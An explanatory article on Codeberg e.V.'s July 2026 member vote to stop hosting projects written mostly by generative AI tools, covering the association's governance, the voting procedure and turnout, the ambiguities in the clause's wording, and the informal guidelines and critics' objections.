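# Codeberg's July 2026 vote to ban mostly AI-generated code projects

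## Codeberg and code hosting before the vote

In July 2026 the members of Codeberg e.V., the German nonprofit association that runs the code-hosting site Codeberg, voted 358 to 144 to stop hosting projects that consist mostly of AI-generated code. It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* reports that a companion motion commits the association never to train AI models on its users' code or data.

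### From a laptop to a release

A code repository holds a program's text files and the history of changes to them. Most developers manage that history with Git, a free program that records each change as a commit, with the altered lines, the author's name, the time and a short message.

To share the program, the student opens an account on a forge, a website that hosts repositories and tools for collaborating on them, and uploads ("pushes") the repository there. GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is the largest forge, and Codeberg is much smaller. The student also adds a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the program, which makes it free/libre and open-source software (FLOSS).

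A few weeks later, a stranger finds that the program fails on pictures from one brand of phone. She fixes the fault in her own copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and discuss before the student accepts or declines it. To check that her fix doesn't break something else, the student can use CI/CD, which automatically builds, tests and releases software on the host's servers. It takes one small instruction file in the repository. Laoutaris (2025), in *Codeberg*, gives an example for the site in which a server fetches the code, installs the other software it needs, runs the tests and builds the program at every push and pull request. Once the student is happy with the result, CI/CD can also produce finished versions for Windows, macOS and Linux, which the forge offers for download as a release.

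All of this costs the host money. The history mostly grows, because a file that the student deletes stays in it unless somebody rewrites the history. Finished programs for three operating systems can take up far more space than the code, and each push runs the tests again, however trivial the change. A photo sorter costs the host very little. A developer who pushes fifty times a day and builds for ten platforms costs much more, and Codeberg charges that developer nothing.

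### An association with three servers

Codeberg started under the working title TeaHub. Its founders raised about €480, which was enough, according to Codeberg's launch announcement, to cover the legal paperwork, registration and the first weeks and months of running costs. They objected that volunteers write huge amounts of free software and then store it on commercial platforms whose plans outsiders can't see or control. According to Laoutaris, Microsoft's purchase of GitHub the year before had added to this concern. After its first month, Codeberg (2019) reported 333 repositories, 379 users and 25 active members, meaning voting members of the association.

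By November 2025 the site had more than 300,000 repositories and more than 200,000 accounts. Codeberg reported in that month's newsletter that the association behind the site had 1,208 members: 786 active, 415 supporting and 7 honorary. Sixty-one of them were companies, which can only join as supporting members and have no vote. Having an account doesn't make someone a member, so there was roughly one vote for every 250 accounts. Membership kept rising, and Codeberg reported 1,691 paying members in May 2026, when it first presented its budget to the public.

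Those members and other donors pay for everything. Membership starts at €24 a year. The association has no large sponsor, venture capital or big customer, and it takes some pride that nobody can pressure it. It spent only about €300 in 2019. Six years later it still had only two part-time employees, one for systems and development and one for administration, helped by volunteers. The site ran on three servers in a rented facility in Berlin. One, a donated machine, had just replaced a server running on only one of its two processors. Codeberg also hopes to run some CI/CD on old hardware powered by solar panels when the sun is out, and has asked the public for broken Apple laptops for this. A few hundred wasteful projects are a real expense for an organisation of this size.

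Members govern the association through an annual assembly, where they discuss proposals before voting on them online. Active members also decide on the budget and elect a presidium of up to eight people every two years. The presidium appoints an executive board of up to three people to handle daily business.

Codeberg runs on Forgejo, a free program for hosting code that anyone can install on their own server. Forgejo began in December 2022 as an offshoot of an older program, Gitea, and since February 2024 its developers have worked independently and no longer take over Gitea's changes. Codeberg e.V. backs the project as its umbrella organisation. Codeberg presents the shared software as a safeguard for users because a project that dislikes its host can move to another Forgejo site without much trouble, and the association even lists alternatives to itself. This affects how much harm an exclusion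 does, which critics and defenders of the ban dispute. A project that has to leave Codeberg can move its files and history to another site with the same software, but it loses Codeberg's free hosting and its place among the other projects there.

### Rules older than the AI ban

Codeberg has always restricted who can use it. It requires a suitable free licence for public work, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe as the one thing users owe in return for a free service. Private repositories, which only their owner and invited people can see, are allowed within narrow limits. Someone who contributes to free software may keep up to 100 MB of private material, such as notes or a side project. A free software team may also keep material private when necessary, such as an unpublished security fix. Codeberg advises companies that want private storage for commercial work to install Forgejo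 themselves, and tells people who don't contribute to free software that it is "not the right place" for them.

Codeberg also asks users to check first if they want more than 750 MiB for Git storage or 1.5 GiB for release files and other attachments, and the association reserves the right to refuse service to a project whose use of resources it considers unreasonable. It doesn't accept payment for exceptions, partly because selling private storage might endanger its nonprofit status. It also dropped a feature that automatically copied repositories from other hosts, because users who were only trying out the site would set up copies and then leave, and the copies kept using disk space and traffic.

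The association already selected projects by licence, purpose and resource use. None of those conditions depended on how the author had produced the code.

Until late 2025, Codeberg's Terms of Use required every hosted project to have a licence approved by the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative, two organisations that keep lists of acceptable software licences. Personal blogs and presentation slides under Creative Commons licences, which are common for texts and pictures, therefore broke the rules. Moderators welcomed them anyway, but Codeberg found that the wording had "confused or scared away" people it wanted, among them authors, artists and makers of free games. The members then agreed on a broader text, which admits creative works and public domain material and uses the official lists as examples. The moderators' leniency had not solved the problem because newcomers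 read the terms and had no way of knowing how they were enforced. The association had this experience less than a year before it voted on AI.

### Agents, vibe coding and the share of code they write

For the first few years, AI programming tools mostly completed code. As the developer typed, a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text and code, suggested the next line or block. A coding agent instead takes over the task. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an LLM that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples.

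Our student might ask an agent to add support for video files and make sure the tests pass. A program called the harness sends the model this request and a list of tools for tasks such as reading files, editing them or running commands. The model replies with a tool call. The harness carries it out, after getting the student's permission if the settings require it, and adds the result to a running record. It then sends the whole record back to the model, which produces the next step. If the code fails to compile, the record includes the error message, which the model can use to try again. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete. Some agents also commit the change or open the pull request themselves.

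Vibe coding means making software by prompting a tool like this, with little or no reading of the code it writes. Plenty of people use agents differently. A careful developer may approve every command and read every edit, while another sets the harness to accept everything and just tries out the program at the end. Either way, the model may have written nearly every line in the repository. Codeberg calls what the vote prohibits "vibe-coded projects", which leaves it unclear whether the ban covers the careful developer's project.

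Nobody has measured how much code AI writes across the industry, and the highest figures come from companies that build the tools. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the model was writing more than 80% of newly merged production code by June, according to Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. Surveys of the wider profession give lower numbers. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, cites the 47% figure from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which 90% of developers also reported using coding agents every week. In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, 1,149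 professionals estimated an average of 42% for 2025, but their figure includes code that AI had "significantly assisted".

Some researchers look for traces of coding agents in repositories instead of asking people. Many agents leave an instruction file in the project or add themselves as co-author in the commit message. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. Adoption was higher among younger projects, and only slightly lower among large and mature projects than among small ones. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) examined more than 180 million repositories from many forges and counted over 320,000 commits a month with traces of agents, in data running to April 2026.

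Khosravani and Mockus's count is a minimum, because users can switch off the signature that Claude Code adds to commit messages, and their searches then find nothing. A narrower search would have missed far more commits. In the data up to October 2025, searching only for commits from Claude Code's own account found 28,154, while also searching for the signature brought the total to 850,157. Khosravani and Mockus also noticed that projects tend to adopt agents either at the start or after years of ordinary development.

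These numbers give only a limited idea of how many projects the Codeberg ban could affect. A trace proves that somebody used an agent, but it is little evidence of whether the agent wrote most of the project. The surveys estimate AI's share of code, not of projects, so 47% of new code could come from a minority of projects that agents write almost entirely, or from a little help in nearly every project. The numbers do establish that heavy AI use was common by the time the members voted, so a ban on mostly AI-generated projects was no longer aimed at a fringe.

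### Why projects were leaving GitHub

Several well-known projects had meanwhile come to Codeberg, some of them because they were irritated by GitHub's push for AI. The programming language Zig moved its main repository on 26 November 2025, mainly because of problems with GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. The Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) says that the service had begun to pick jobs seemingly at random, and that the resulting backlog left even changes to the main version of the code unchecked. The foundation decided to leave rather than spend donations on more machines to work around the fault. As a "bonus", it expected fewer violations of Zig's ban on AI contributions on a site that did not keep urging people to file reports with Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant.

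AI was the main reason Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system whose users traditionally compile their own software, began moving to Codeberg. The project announced its presence there in February 2026, and PC Gamer's *After Microsoft couldn't keep its AI hands to itself* quotes its explanation: "mostly because of the continuous attempts to force Copilot usage". Gentoo was moving less than Zig. It has always kept its main repositories on its own servers, and it began to shift only the copies through which outsiders send in changes.

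Gentoo and Zig both had their own AI rules before they came to Codeberg. Gentoo's council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid contributions created with the help of AI tools. The policy, which Górny (2024) circulated to the developers, can be revisited if a tool appears without the usual problems. heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* lists those problems as copyright, quality and ethics. The Zig Software Foundation's *Code of Conduct* goes further, ruling out LLMs for code, prose, translation, correcting grammar, brainstorming and finding bugs.

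*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026), written by someone who works for the foundation, best explains why Zig is so strict. Reviewing a newcomer's first pull request often takes a maintainer longer than writing the change would. The maintainer is betting that the newcomer will stay, learn the code and earn trust. Zig was already receiving more pull requests than its reviewers could handle when the AI-written ones began to arrive. Some didn't compile, and some were ten thousand lines long and came from people who had never contributed before. Other authors passed on a chatbot's mistaken answers as their own. Cro accepts that a good contributor could use an LLM, but sees no reason to bet on someone who does while so many others are waiting. The argument is persuasive for a project short of reviewers, but it doesn't apply to a repository whose owner asks nobody for a review.

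A project's rule also covers only contributions to that project. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, is written in Zig and has belonged to Anthropic since December 2025. Bun's developers, who rely heavily on AI, keep their own modified copy of Zig and used it to make Bun compile four times faster (Willison, 2026). Zig can refuse AI-written changes from that copy but cannot stop Bun's developers from making them, since Zig is free software and anyone may alter it.

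A code host's rule against AI-generated code also applies to developers whom no project's rule could affect, such as someone who works alone, takes no contributions and is content with every line the agent wrote. The host enforces its rule by removing the developer's project from the site, whereas a project would only decline a change. Zig and Gentoo did not need Codeberg to have such a rule to keep AI code out of their own repositories. Gentoo had done so without one for almost two years while still taking contributions through GitHub.

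## How the members voted

Gentoo's council could ban AI-written contributions on its own. Codeberg's leaders could not do the same for their site, because the association's members have to approve the Terms of Use. Codeberg's *Bylaws* list the terms among the matters for the general assembly, their name for the annual assembly. (Only the German bylaws are binding. The details here follow the association's unofficial English translation, as it stood in December 2025.)

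### From a pull request to a ballot

Codeberg keeps its rules as text files in a public repository. To change them, someone proposes new wording in a pull request, the members vote on it, and the association merges it if they agree. In 2019, when Codeberg had 38 active members, it used this process to vote on a change to its bylaws and reported 28 votes for, none against and four abstentions.

The AI proposal, pull request 1253, added a clause against projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. In *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, マリウス (Marius), a solo developer who opposes the change, dates it to 29 June 2026 and a separate proposal against cryptocurrency projects to 2 July. The AI proposal's author argued, among other things, that LLMs make software harder to maintain, damage the environment and are backed by corporations that support war crimes, according to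 *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, an unsigned summary of a video by the YouTuber Theo.

Under the bylaws, the association invites members at least six weeks before the assembly and includes the agenda and any requests it already has. Members can submit more requests until two weeks before the meeting. Voting lasted 14 days and ended on 22 July, so it began around 8 July. The assembly took place before that, which puts the deadline for requests at about 24 June at the latest. If the 29 June date for the pull request is right, its wording appeared after the deadline. Either the board already had the request by then, or the assembly agreed to take it up late, which the bylaws permit.

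Members can change Codeberg's Terms of Use, which apply to everyone with an account, by a simple majority, and the invitation to the vote doesn't have to include the exact wording. The rules are stricter for the bylaws, which apply only to the association's members. Changing them takes two thirds of the votes, and the invitation must include both the old text and the new.

The assembly took place online. An anonymous forum user, who claimed to be a voting member and to have attended, wrote that each proposal got a short presentation and a few minutes of questions. The text was already final, so questions could only clarify it. The presenters had mentioned server load, and this user wanted to know whether AI-generated projects on the site were a problem for the servers. The user phrased the question badly and got an answer about crawlers, which download pages from Codeberg in bulk. One anonymous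 recollection is weak evidence about a whole meeting, but it fits Codeberg's own outline of the procedure, which put a live discussion before the vote. It also suggests that at least one member had to vote without an answer about the ban's main practical justification.

In the email that the same user posted, the poll was titled "Disallow vibe-coded projects (Terms of Use amendment)", and members were asked whether they agreed to the linked changes in the pull request. As the user remembered it, the voting page quoted the amendment and offered three choices: agree, disagree or abstain. The clause is somewhat broader than the title, since it also covers a careful developer who reads every line that the agent writes.

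Codeberg wrote the voting software itself. For each poll, the program generates random 40-character tokens, stores them in a database and emails one to each voter. The voter pastes the token into a web form and picks an answer. The program marks the token as used and adds one to the counter for that answer. Codeberg states that its logs don't connect tokens with answers, and that it doesn't know which member received which token. To keep votes private, the program records only the totals, so nobody can recount the ballots or check, for example, whether members who host projects voted differently from members who only donate.

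OSNews reported the result on 22 July, the day voting closed, and Codeberg published its announcement, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, the next day. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl wrote it. Richter and Zijl belonged to the executive board that the presidium had appointed for 2025–2026. The members approved a clause but did not vote on the announcement, so its long case against LLMs and its informal guidelines on which projects are safe come from the three writers.

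### What 358 votes amount to

The members cast 516 ballots: 358 for the ban, 144 against and 14 abstentions. Press reports gave different percentages, mostly because of the abstentions. Bada (2026), in *L'anti-GitHub européen dit non au code écrit par Claude et Codex*, gives 71%, which is the share of support among the 502 members who voted for or against. With the abstentions included, support was 69.4%. OSNews wrongly reported that "over 70% of Codeberg members" had voted for the ban, since about half of the eligible members didn't vote.

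Codeberg gave turnout only as "around 50%" of active members. That implies about 1,030 people with a vote, up from 786 in November 2025.

| Share of | Size of the group | Voted for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Members who took a side | 502 | 71.3% |
| All ballots cast | 516 | 69.4% |
| Active members (estimate) | about 1,030 | about 35% |
| Accounts on the site, November 2025 | over 200,000 | under 0.2% |

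The third row depends on how loosely Codeberg rounded the turnout. At 45% turnout, about 31% of roughly 1,150 active members would have voted yes, compared with 38% of about 940 at 55% turnout. The membership figures allow a rough check. In November, about 65% of paying members could vote. If that share still held for the 1,691 paying members in May 2026, about 1,100 people could vote and turnout was 47%.

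A turnout of one third of the active members is enough, because the bylaws set no minimum and let any properly summoned assembly make decisions. A motion passes by simple majority, and a tie counts as a rejection. The AI clause would also have met the stricter two-thirds requirement for changing the bylaws, since it got 358 votes and two thirds of 516 is 344.

The members who stayed away probably didn't change the outcome either. Had all 516 or so of them voted, about 365 (71%) would have had to vote no to defeat the ban, opposing it about as heavily as the voters supported it. Codeberg described the turnout as high, and half is respectable for an online ballot on a change to a website's terms. Turnout was higher when the association had only a few dozen members, though that is a poor comparison for one with about a thousand eligible voters. In the 2019 poll, 32 of the 38 active members voted,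 and Codeberg (2020) reported that 27 members voted and 14 did not when they chose a new auditor.

The result is much weaker evidence of what people outside the association think. About 0.5% of account holders could vote, based on the last published number of accounts. These members had chosen to pay to support a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, and people who do that may well dislike AI tools more than the site's average user. OSNews nevertheless presented the vote as a sign of what programmers think of AI, arguing that programming is an art and artists reject AI. In the JetBrains survey, the great majority of developers reported using coding agents every week. The two results are compatible, because a developer may use an agent every day and still not want a small charity to store whatever other people's agents produce. Nobody has asked Codeberg's other users the hosting question that the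 members voted on.

### The motion on training data

At the same assembly, the members also considered the motion that commits Codeberg never to train AI on its users' code or data. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) commented that Codeberg was never likely to do so. The association had already written in its privacy policy that it didn't want to need its users' data. It would also have had little to gain from such training, since it sells nothing, unlike GitHub's owner, which sells an AI coding assistant.

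Codeberg's announcement gives no vote count for the promise on training data. It calls the vote on AI-generated projects the "more controversial" of the two, which suggests that the promise passed by a wider margin. Slashdot's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency and LLM-Generated Code Projects* (2026) quotes a report by the technology site Hackaday that the promise "easily passed", but the report also wrongly describes it as a ban on scraping, the bulk copying of pages by crawlers.

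That mistake matters to anyone who hopes the motion will protect their code, because the motion binds only Codeberg. An AI company can still download a public repository and train a model on it. Codeberg can slow the crawlers down, and its administrators have put a lot of work into doing so, but that work began before the vote.

The motion also said that Codeberg, as an association, considers these technologies "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software". Because members voted on this statement and the promise about data together, the size of the majority doesn't show how many agree with the statement. A member might want the promise but find the statement absurd, perhaps because they maintain free software with an LLM's help every day. The 144 members who voted against the ban on AI-generated projects give some reason to think that agreement with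 the statement is far from unanimous.

### Complaints about notice

マリウス concedes that an assembly vote is "more process than most platforms bother with", but objects to the late notice. The AI clause does not affect マリウス, who wrote every published project by hand. マリウス learned of the new terms from a banner on the site when the decision was already final, and would have liked to see the banner earlier, with a link to a discussion thread or at least a poll.

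Codeberg had handled an earlier change better. Before broadening its licence rules in 2025, it held "long discussions" with members and people from the wider community, then put the text to the assembly. It can also reach all its users, as it did that autumn when it emailed them about a new privacy policy. Hardly anyone stood to lose from the licence change, but the AI clause needed longer discussion because people could lose their hosting under it.

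The proposal was a public pull request, and anyone watching that repository had about three weeks before voting closed, but most users of a code host have no reason to watch the repository where it keeps its bylaws. According to the summary of Theo's video, the main debate among members took place in a forum that only members could read. Theo had moved to Codeberg weeks earlier and donated thousands of dollars, and wanted to follow a debate about the site's future without joining the association. According to the summary, Codeberg replied that volunteers had no capacity to publish ongoing discussions and that anyone could become a member. One member of the presidium added that the public can't read a lawmaker's unfinished bill either.

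Theo pointed to Linux kernel developers, who argue on public mailing lists. But the comparison with a bill is better than Theo admits. People do draft bills in private, and Codeberg published the finished text before the vote, as a parliament would. However, a parliament's agenda gets reported, while Codeberg's users had no such warning unless they went looking.

Public discussion started once the result was known. The anonymous member wrote that other users then came to the pull request with questions, and that Codeberg closed the thread and directed them to a chat room. This can't have affected the vote, which was over, but it left people who had just learned of the rule without a public page where they could ask about it and find the answer later. The member saw little point in a brief chat about a settled matter. Users could also raise the subject at the weekly online meetings that Codeberg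 began holding in 2025, which are open to everyone, but a meeting doesn't replace a written answer either.

Codeberg's ballot limited what members could express. Some of the 358 supporters may have preferred storage limits for AI-heavy projects, or a much stricter ban, and the count can't separate them from those who wanted exactly this clause. A ranked ballot can record more of these preferences. Debian (2026), the volunteer project behind another version of the Linux operating system, voted on LLMs a month later and let its members rank eight proposals and "none of the above". In pair-by-pair counts of the ballots, 273 voters preferred allowing AI-assisted contributions with conditions to banning LLM contributions through Debian's founding Social Contract, and 111 preferred the ban. A milder proposal to reject LLMs "as far as practical" beat the same ban by 213 to 88 but lost to the conditional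 permission by 257 to 125. Debian was deciding how people may contribute to its own system, so these results don't show what Codeberg's members think about hosting.

### The case for letting members decide

It's reasonable for members to decide what the service is for, because they keep it running by helping to pay for the servers and approving the budget. If AI-generated projects fill the disks, the association has to find the money for new disks, while an account holder who dislikes the result can leave with only the trouble of moving.

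Active membership, which carries a vote, is also cheap. The minimum fee is €24, the same as for supporting members, and the bylaws let students and unemployed people ask to pay €12. Any individual who wants to take part in the association or a project it supports can apply. The board may refuse without giving reasons, but the applicant can appeal to the assembly. Members don't get extra votes for paying more. Companies can't get a vote at all, so an AI company can't join and vote to keep its customers' projects on the site.

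Giving every account a vote would create problems of its own. Anyone can open an account for free, and many of the 200,000 probably belong to people who tried the site once. A binding poll of accounts would encourage both AI enthusiasts and AI opponents to register in bulk. Codeberg has dealt with crowds of unwanted users before, in early 2020, when spammers tried to post thousands of comments on its projects and the clean-up took hours. Membership fees and an application form provide some crude protection against bulk registration.

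The next month, SourceHut (2026), a smaller forge, asked its users in an open discussion whether it should restrict LLMs. The users broadly supported restrictions but had no vote, and SourceHut's staff made the decision and said so. SourceHut announced its new terms on 27 August, two weeks before they took effect for new projects. They are far stricter than Codeberg's rule and cover even AI-assisted code and emails. At Codeberg, about a thousand members could both discuss the ban and vote on it, while most users could do neither. In *Codeberg Divides*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) accepts that Codeberg was within its rights, but thinks that a democratic host is not necessarily a predictable one.

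The complaint about notice still stands. A low fee helps only those who know a vote is coming, and someone who spotted the pull request on 29 June had about nine days to apply before the ballots went out. Codeberg could have put up the banner in June, with a link to the pull request, and still left the decision to its members. A discussion open to all would have needed moderators, and volunteers may not have had the time. But the banner would have taken almost no extra work, since Codeberg put one up anyway three weeks later.

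Opponents inside the association can still try to reverse the decision before next year's assembly. Under the bylaws, when the association has more than 1,000 members, any 100 of them can demand an extraordinary assembly by writing to the presidium with their reasons. The anonymous member believed that opponents would have to wait until next year. The 144 who voted against the ban would be enough to demand an assembly, but because the ballot was secret, they would first have to identify each other. According to the summary, Theo planned to apply for membership and argue the case from inside.

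## What the rule on AI-generated projects says

The rule is two sentences long, and Borisov reproduces it in full in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*. The first sentence states that users "must not share projects that mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. The second gives two reasons, about copyright and harmful code. The rule is point 7 in a list of requirements for hosted content, which also includes the licence requirement and the limits on private repositories.

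The informal guidelines in Codeberg's announcement, which the members didn't vote on, differ from the clause in several places.

### The wording

The ban covers what people "share", so it applies to what they put on Codeberg, not to how they work. A developer who builds one program with Claude and hosts it elsewhere can keep using Codeberg for other projects. The word "share" fits public repositories best. Keeping a script in a private repository isn't sharing it in the ordinary sense, but inviting three colleagues to look at it arguably is, and the clause doesn't distinguish between the two. It also has no exception for projects that were already on the site. Keeping a project public means continuing to share it, so the natural reading is that the clause applied to old uploads as soon as it took effect.

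"Projects" is a looser word than "repositories". An application may have one repository for its server and another for its phone app. If a person wrote the server and an agent wrote the app, the outcome depends on whether a moderator counts them as one project or two. Copied libraries raise a similar problem, because many developers keep them in their own repositories. A developer with 5,000 lines of agent-written code could add a handwritten library of 20,000 lines and bring AI's share of the repository down to 20%. The clause doesn't rule this out, though no sensible moderator would accept it.

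"Mostly consist of code" is ambiguous too. A game with hundreds of hand-drawn pictures and a small program written by an agent consists mostly of art, so on a literal reading the clause doesn't apply to it. Borisov reads the clause as asking whether AI produced most of the code, in which case the game would be banned. The members probably meant it his way, since the poll was about "vibe-coded projects". On either reading, the clause covers only code. Codeberg had opened its terms to creative works the year before, and this clause wouldn't stop anyone from publishing an AI-written novel there, although it does prohibit a 50-line AI-written script.

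The clause names Claude and OpenAI Codex only as examples of the tools it covers ("including services such as"). A model that runs on the developer's own computer is presumably covered too, though it isn't a service. The two examples suggest that the drafters had in mind tools that produce whole functions and files, but "written by" could also describe a single line that an AI tool suggests and the developer accepts. The clause doesn't distinguish between these uses.

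The stated reasons, in the second sentence, are that such projects have "an unclear copyright status" and "little safeguards" against harmful code. The sentence also refers to other points in the same list, including the free licence requirement. These reasons are claims about all mostly AI-written projects, not conditions that a particular project could meet, so a developer who documented the origin of each line and paid for a security audit would still be breaking the rule.

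The reasons for the rule might still help a moderator interpret "mostly". A forum post, *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law*, argues that the vague word is meant to ensure enough human input for the person sharing the code to own its copyright under German law. If so, counting lines is the wrong test, since someone can make all the important design decisions and type very little. But the post cites no statement from Codeberg that supports this, and the clause itself is about who wrote the code.

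### Measure, period and human review

In ordinary English "mostly" means more than half, but the clause doesn't specify a unit of measurement. Lines of code are the obvious choice, but a moderator could also count files, changes, or the program's core parts. The clause doesn't specify a time period either. "Consist of" suggests the project as it stands today, so deleted code wouldn't count, whoever wrote it. A project could then be acceptable in March and break the rules in October without anyone having decided to change how they work.

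Borisov points out that the rule has no exception for code that a human has reviewed, but some reports added one. Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons* describes the ban as covering mostly AI-generated repositories "lacking human oversight". Those words aren't in the clause, but they resemble Codeberg's complaint in the announcement that it is getting harder to recognise projects made "without any meaningful human oversight and input". OSNews overstated the rule by calling it a "complete ban", and a reader replied under the article that developers may still use AI assistants.

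The clause has no exception for code that a developer has reviewed. It therefore permits a program that is 40% agent-written even if the developer read none of the agent's code, and prohibits one that is 60% agent-written even if the developer read and tested every line. If the concern is harmful code, the first program is probably riskier.

Codeberg's leaders may be able to close some of these gaps themselves. traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects* reproduces the discussion under the cryptocurrency proposal, which went to the same assembly. When a commenter suggested better wording, the proposal's author replied that the text could no longer be changed because it had gone out for the vote, but that the presidium or board could make "small clarifications" later. A note that copied libraries don't count would presumably qualify. An exemption for reviewed code would be hard to call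 small, because it would let in a whole class of projects that the members voted to exclude.

### The informal guidelines

Codeberg ends its announcement with a list of examples, which it calls "early, but informal guidelines". It admits that it can't give developers an easy answer about their own projects. The examples fall into three groups.

| What Codeberg expects | Projects and uses |
|---|---|
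| Unlikely to be affected | Projects with an active community that maintains the software; projects with a significant history from before LLMs; projects whose maintainers accepted LLM-generated contributions but otherwise don't use LLMs heavily |
| Discouraged but probably tolerated | Side projects and experiments that use few resources; special-purpose tools and scripts that wouldn't find a community anyway |
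| Possibly no longer welcome | Projects that agents create autonomously; projects written and maintained with heavy use of LLMs; projects that use far more storage or CI/CD than the people involved could have filled by hand; projects closely tied to LLMs, such as LLM-written tools for using LLMs; users who send LLM contributions to projects that forbid them |

Most of these cases depend on a project's community, history and use of resources, which the clause doesn't mention. A program that agents mostly wrote breaks the clause even if thirty people maintain it, yet Codeberg expects projects with an active community to be safe. The same program also fits the description "written and maintained with heavy use of LLMs", so it is among the projects that may have to leave. Codeberg hasn't explained which description takes precedence.

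The guidelines are mostly more lenient than the clause, but they also cover some cases the clause doesn't. They apply to someone who sends AI-written pull requests to a project with a ban like Zig's, even if that person hasn't shared a project of their own. A developer who writes every line by hand and has an LLM test and criticise the result might count as a heavy user, though AI wrote none of the code. The category of projects closely tied to LLMs, as worded, also covers handwritten programs for managing prompts. Codeberg may not intend to exclude these, since its own example is an LLM-written tool.

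The guidelines also fit poorly with the two reasons in the clause. If AI-written code has an unclear copyright status, a small script that uses little storage has the same problem as a large application. An active community does offer some protection against harmful code, because more people read the code. Heavy CI/CD use is irrelevant to both reasons. The guidelines make much more sense as a way to protect servers and volunteers' time, which a good part of the announcement is about.

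マリウス objects to using community as a measure of anything. Most free software developers work alone, マリウス argues, and their "community" is a few users who ask for features or report bugs. A personal project has only ever needed a working build, ideally a licence and maybe a short description. This is a fair description of free software but a fairly weak objection to the rule, which doesn't affect solo developers who write code by hand. Codeberg will probably leave small AI-written tools alone too. People starting something larger with an agent have a real grievance, because every project begins without a community and theirs would depend on Codeberg's tolerance while trying to attract one.

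### Three invented projects

Suppose an old project has switched to agents and now has 80,000 handwritten lines and 30,000 that AI wrote. AI's share is 27%, so by lines the project doesn't "mostly consist" of AI-written code and the clause permits it. But AI wrote 90% of the changes over the last year, so counting only recent work would give the opposite result. The wording gives little support to that method.

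AI's share of the project could later pass half. This would happen without the program growing if an agent rewrote a little over 25,000 of the old lines. It could also happen through ordinary growth. If all 30,000 AI-written lines date from last year, when people added about 3,300, the same pace would bring AI's share past half in just under two years.

The project is unlikely to be affected under the guidelines, because it has a significant history from before LLMs. Agents now do most of the maintenance, but they didn't write most of the program, so it only partly fits the description "written and maintained" with heavy LLM use. It will still have that history in two years, when the clause would exclude it. The guidelines thus protect projects that adopt agents after years of ordinary development, but not those that start with agents, even where the amount of AI-written code is the same.

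Suppose someone asks an agent for a 2,000-line script to sort their invoices, and puts it in a public repository under a free licence. AI wrote all of it, and the clause has no minimum size or exception for personal use, so the script clearly breaks the rule. Under the guidelines, Codeberg discourages it but will probably tolerate it. The script would take up around 80 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of Codeberg's 100 MB allowance for private material. If the owner made the repository private, it would be doubtful whether they were sharing the script at all.

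Moderators may tolerate the script, but the Terms of Use still don't permit it. A conscientious user who reads only the terms will delete it or never upload it, while a less careful one will leave it up and probably hear nothing. Codeberg had the same problem with its old licence rule and changed the terms to match the moderators' practice. With AI, it adopted a clause and, a day after voting closed, announced a practice more lenient than the clause.

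One person might build an application with agents that write nearly all of the code, run CI/CD on every push and produce large release files for many platforms. The clause prohibits this project because agents wrote nearly all of the code, regardless of its server use. The guidelines also prohibit it, because it combines heavy LLM use with far more storage and CI/CD than one person would normally need. Codeberg adds that projects like this don't have to move right away.

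Codeberg complains most about this case in its announcement, but it hardly needed a new clause to deal with it. The resource rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions* already let it refuse service to such a project. Those rules apply equally to a developer who writes all the code by hand and wastes just as many resources, whom the new clause doesn't cover.

### The dispute over "mostly"

Ronacher's more basic objection is that he can't tell whether he is complying with the rule. "I could not assign authorship percentages to my recent projects," he writes, and he finds the rule "quite vague". He thinks a harsher line would probably be better. In his view, Codeberg should say so if it wants no LLM involvement, and if it objects to spam and excessive use of resources, it should write rules about those. He argues that the current rule leaves the details to moderators and to a community that,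 judging by the tone of the discussion, already draws a much harder line than the text. He expects people in the middle to leave.

Better records wouldn't solve his problem. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and the developer rewrites 60 of them by hand. The developer then asks the agent to rename a variable, which alters 30 of the rewritten lines. The code is 100% AI-written if credit goes to whoever wrote the first draft. If credit goes to whoever last changed each line, it was 40% AI-written before the renaming and is 70% now. Codeberg hasn't said which measure to use, so even a developer with a perfect log of a year's work like this would have no obvious percentage to report.

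A ban on all AI-written code would remove the need to count how much of a project is AI-written, and SourceHut chose stricter wording of this kind a month later. But such a ban would also expel the old project with 80,000 handwritten lines, along with any maintainer who knowingly merged one AI-written fix. Codeberg's members didn't vote for that. AI tools are so widespread that a total ban would exclude many projects the association has said it wants to keep.

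マリウス has worked out a narrower rule, under which authors would tick a box to declare that a repository contains LLM-generated code. Codeberg would move the repository to a separate set of servers with fixed quotas, perhaps charge the author for what it uses, and attach a notice disclaiming responsibility for its quality. Anyone who made a false declaration and was caught would be permanently banned. The advantage is that storage and computing time are easy to measure, and nobody would have to decide whether AI wrote most of a project. Charging authors would be awkward because Codeberg doesn't accept payment for exceptions to its rules. Quotas alone would avoid that problem, but they would satisfy only members who object to the cost. マリウス considers cost the actual problem, but the clause cites copyright and harmful code, which quotas wouldn't address.

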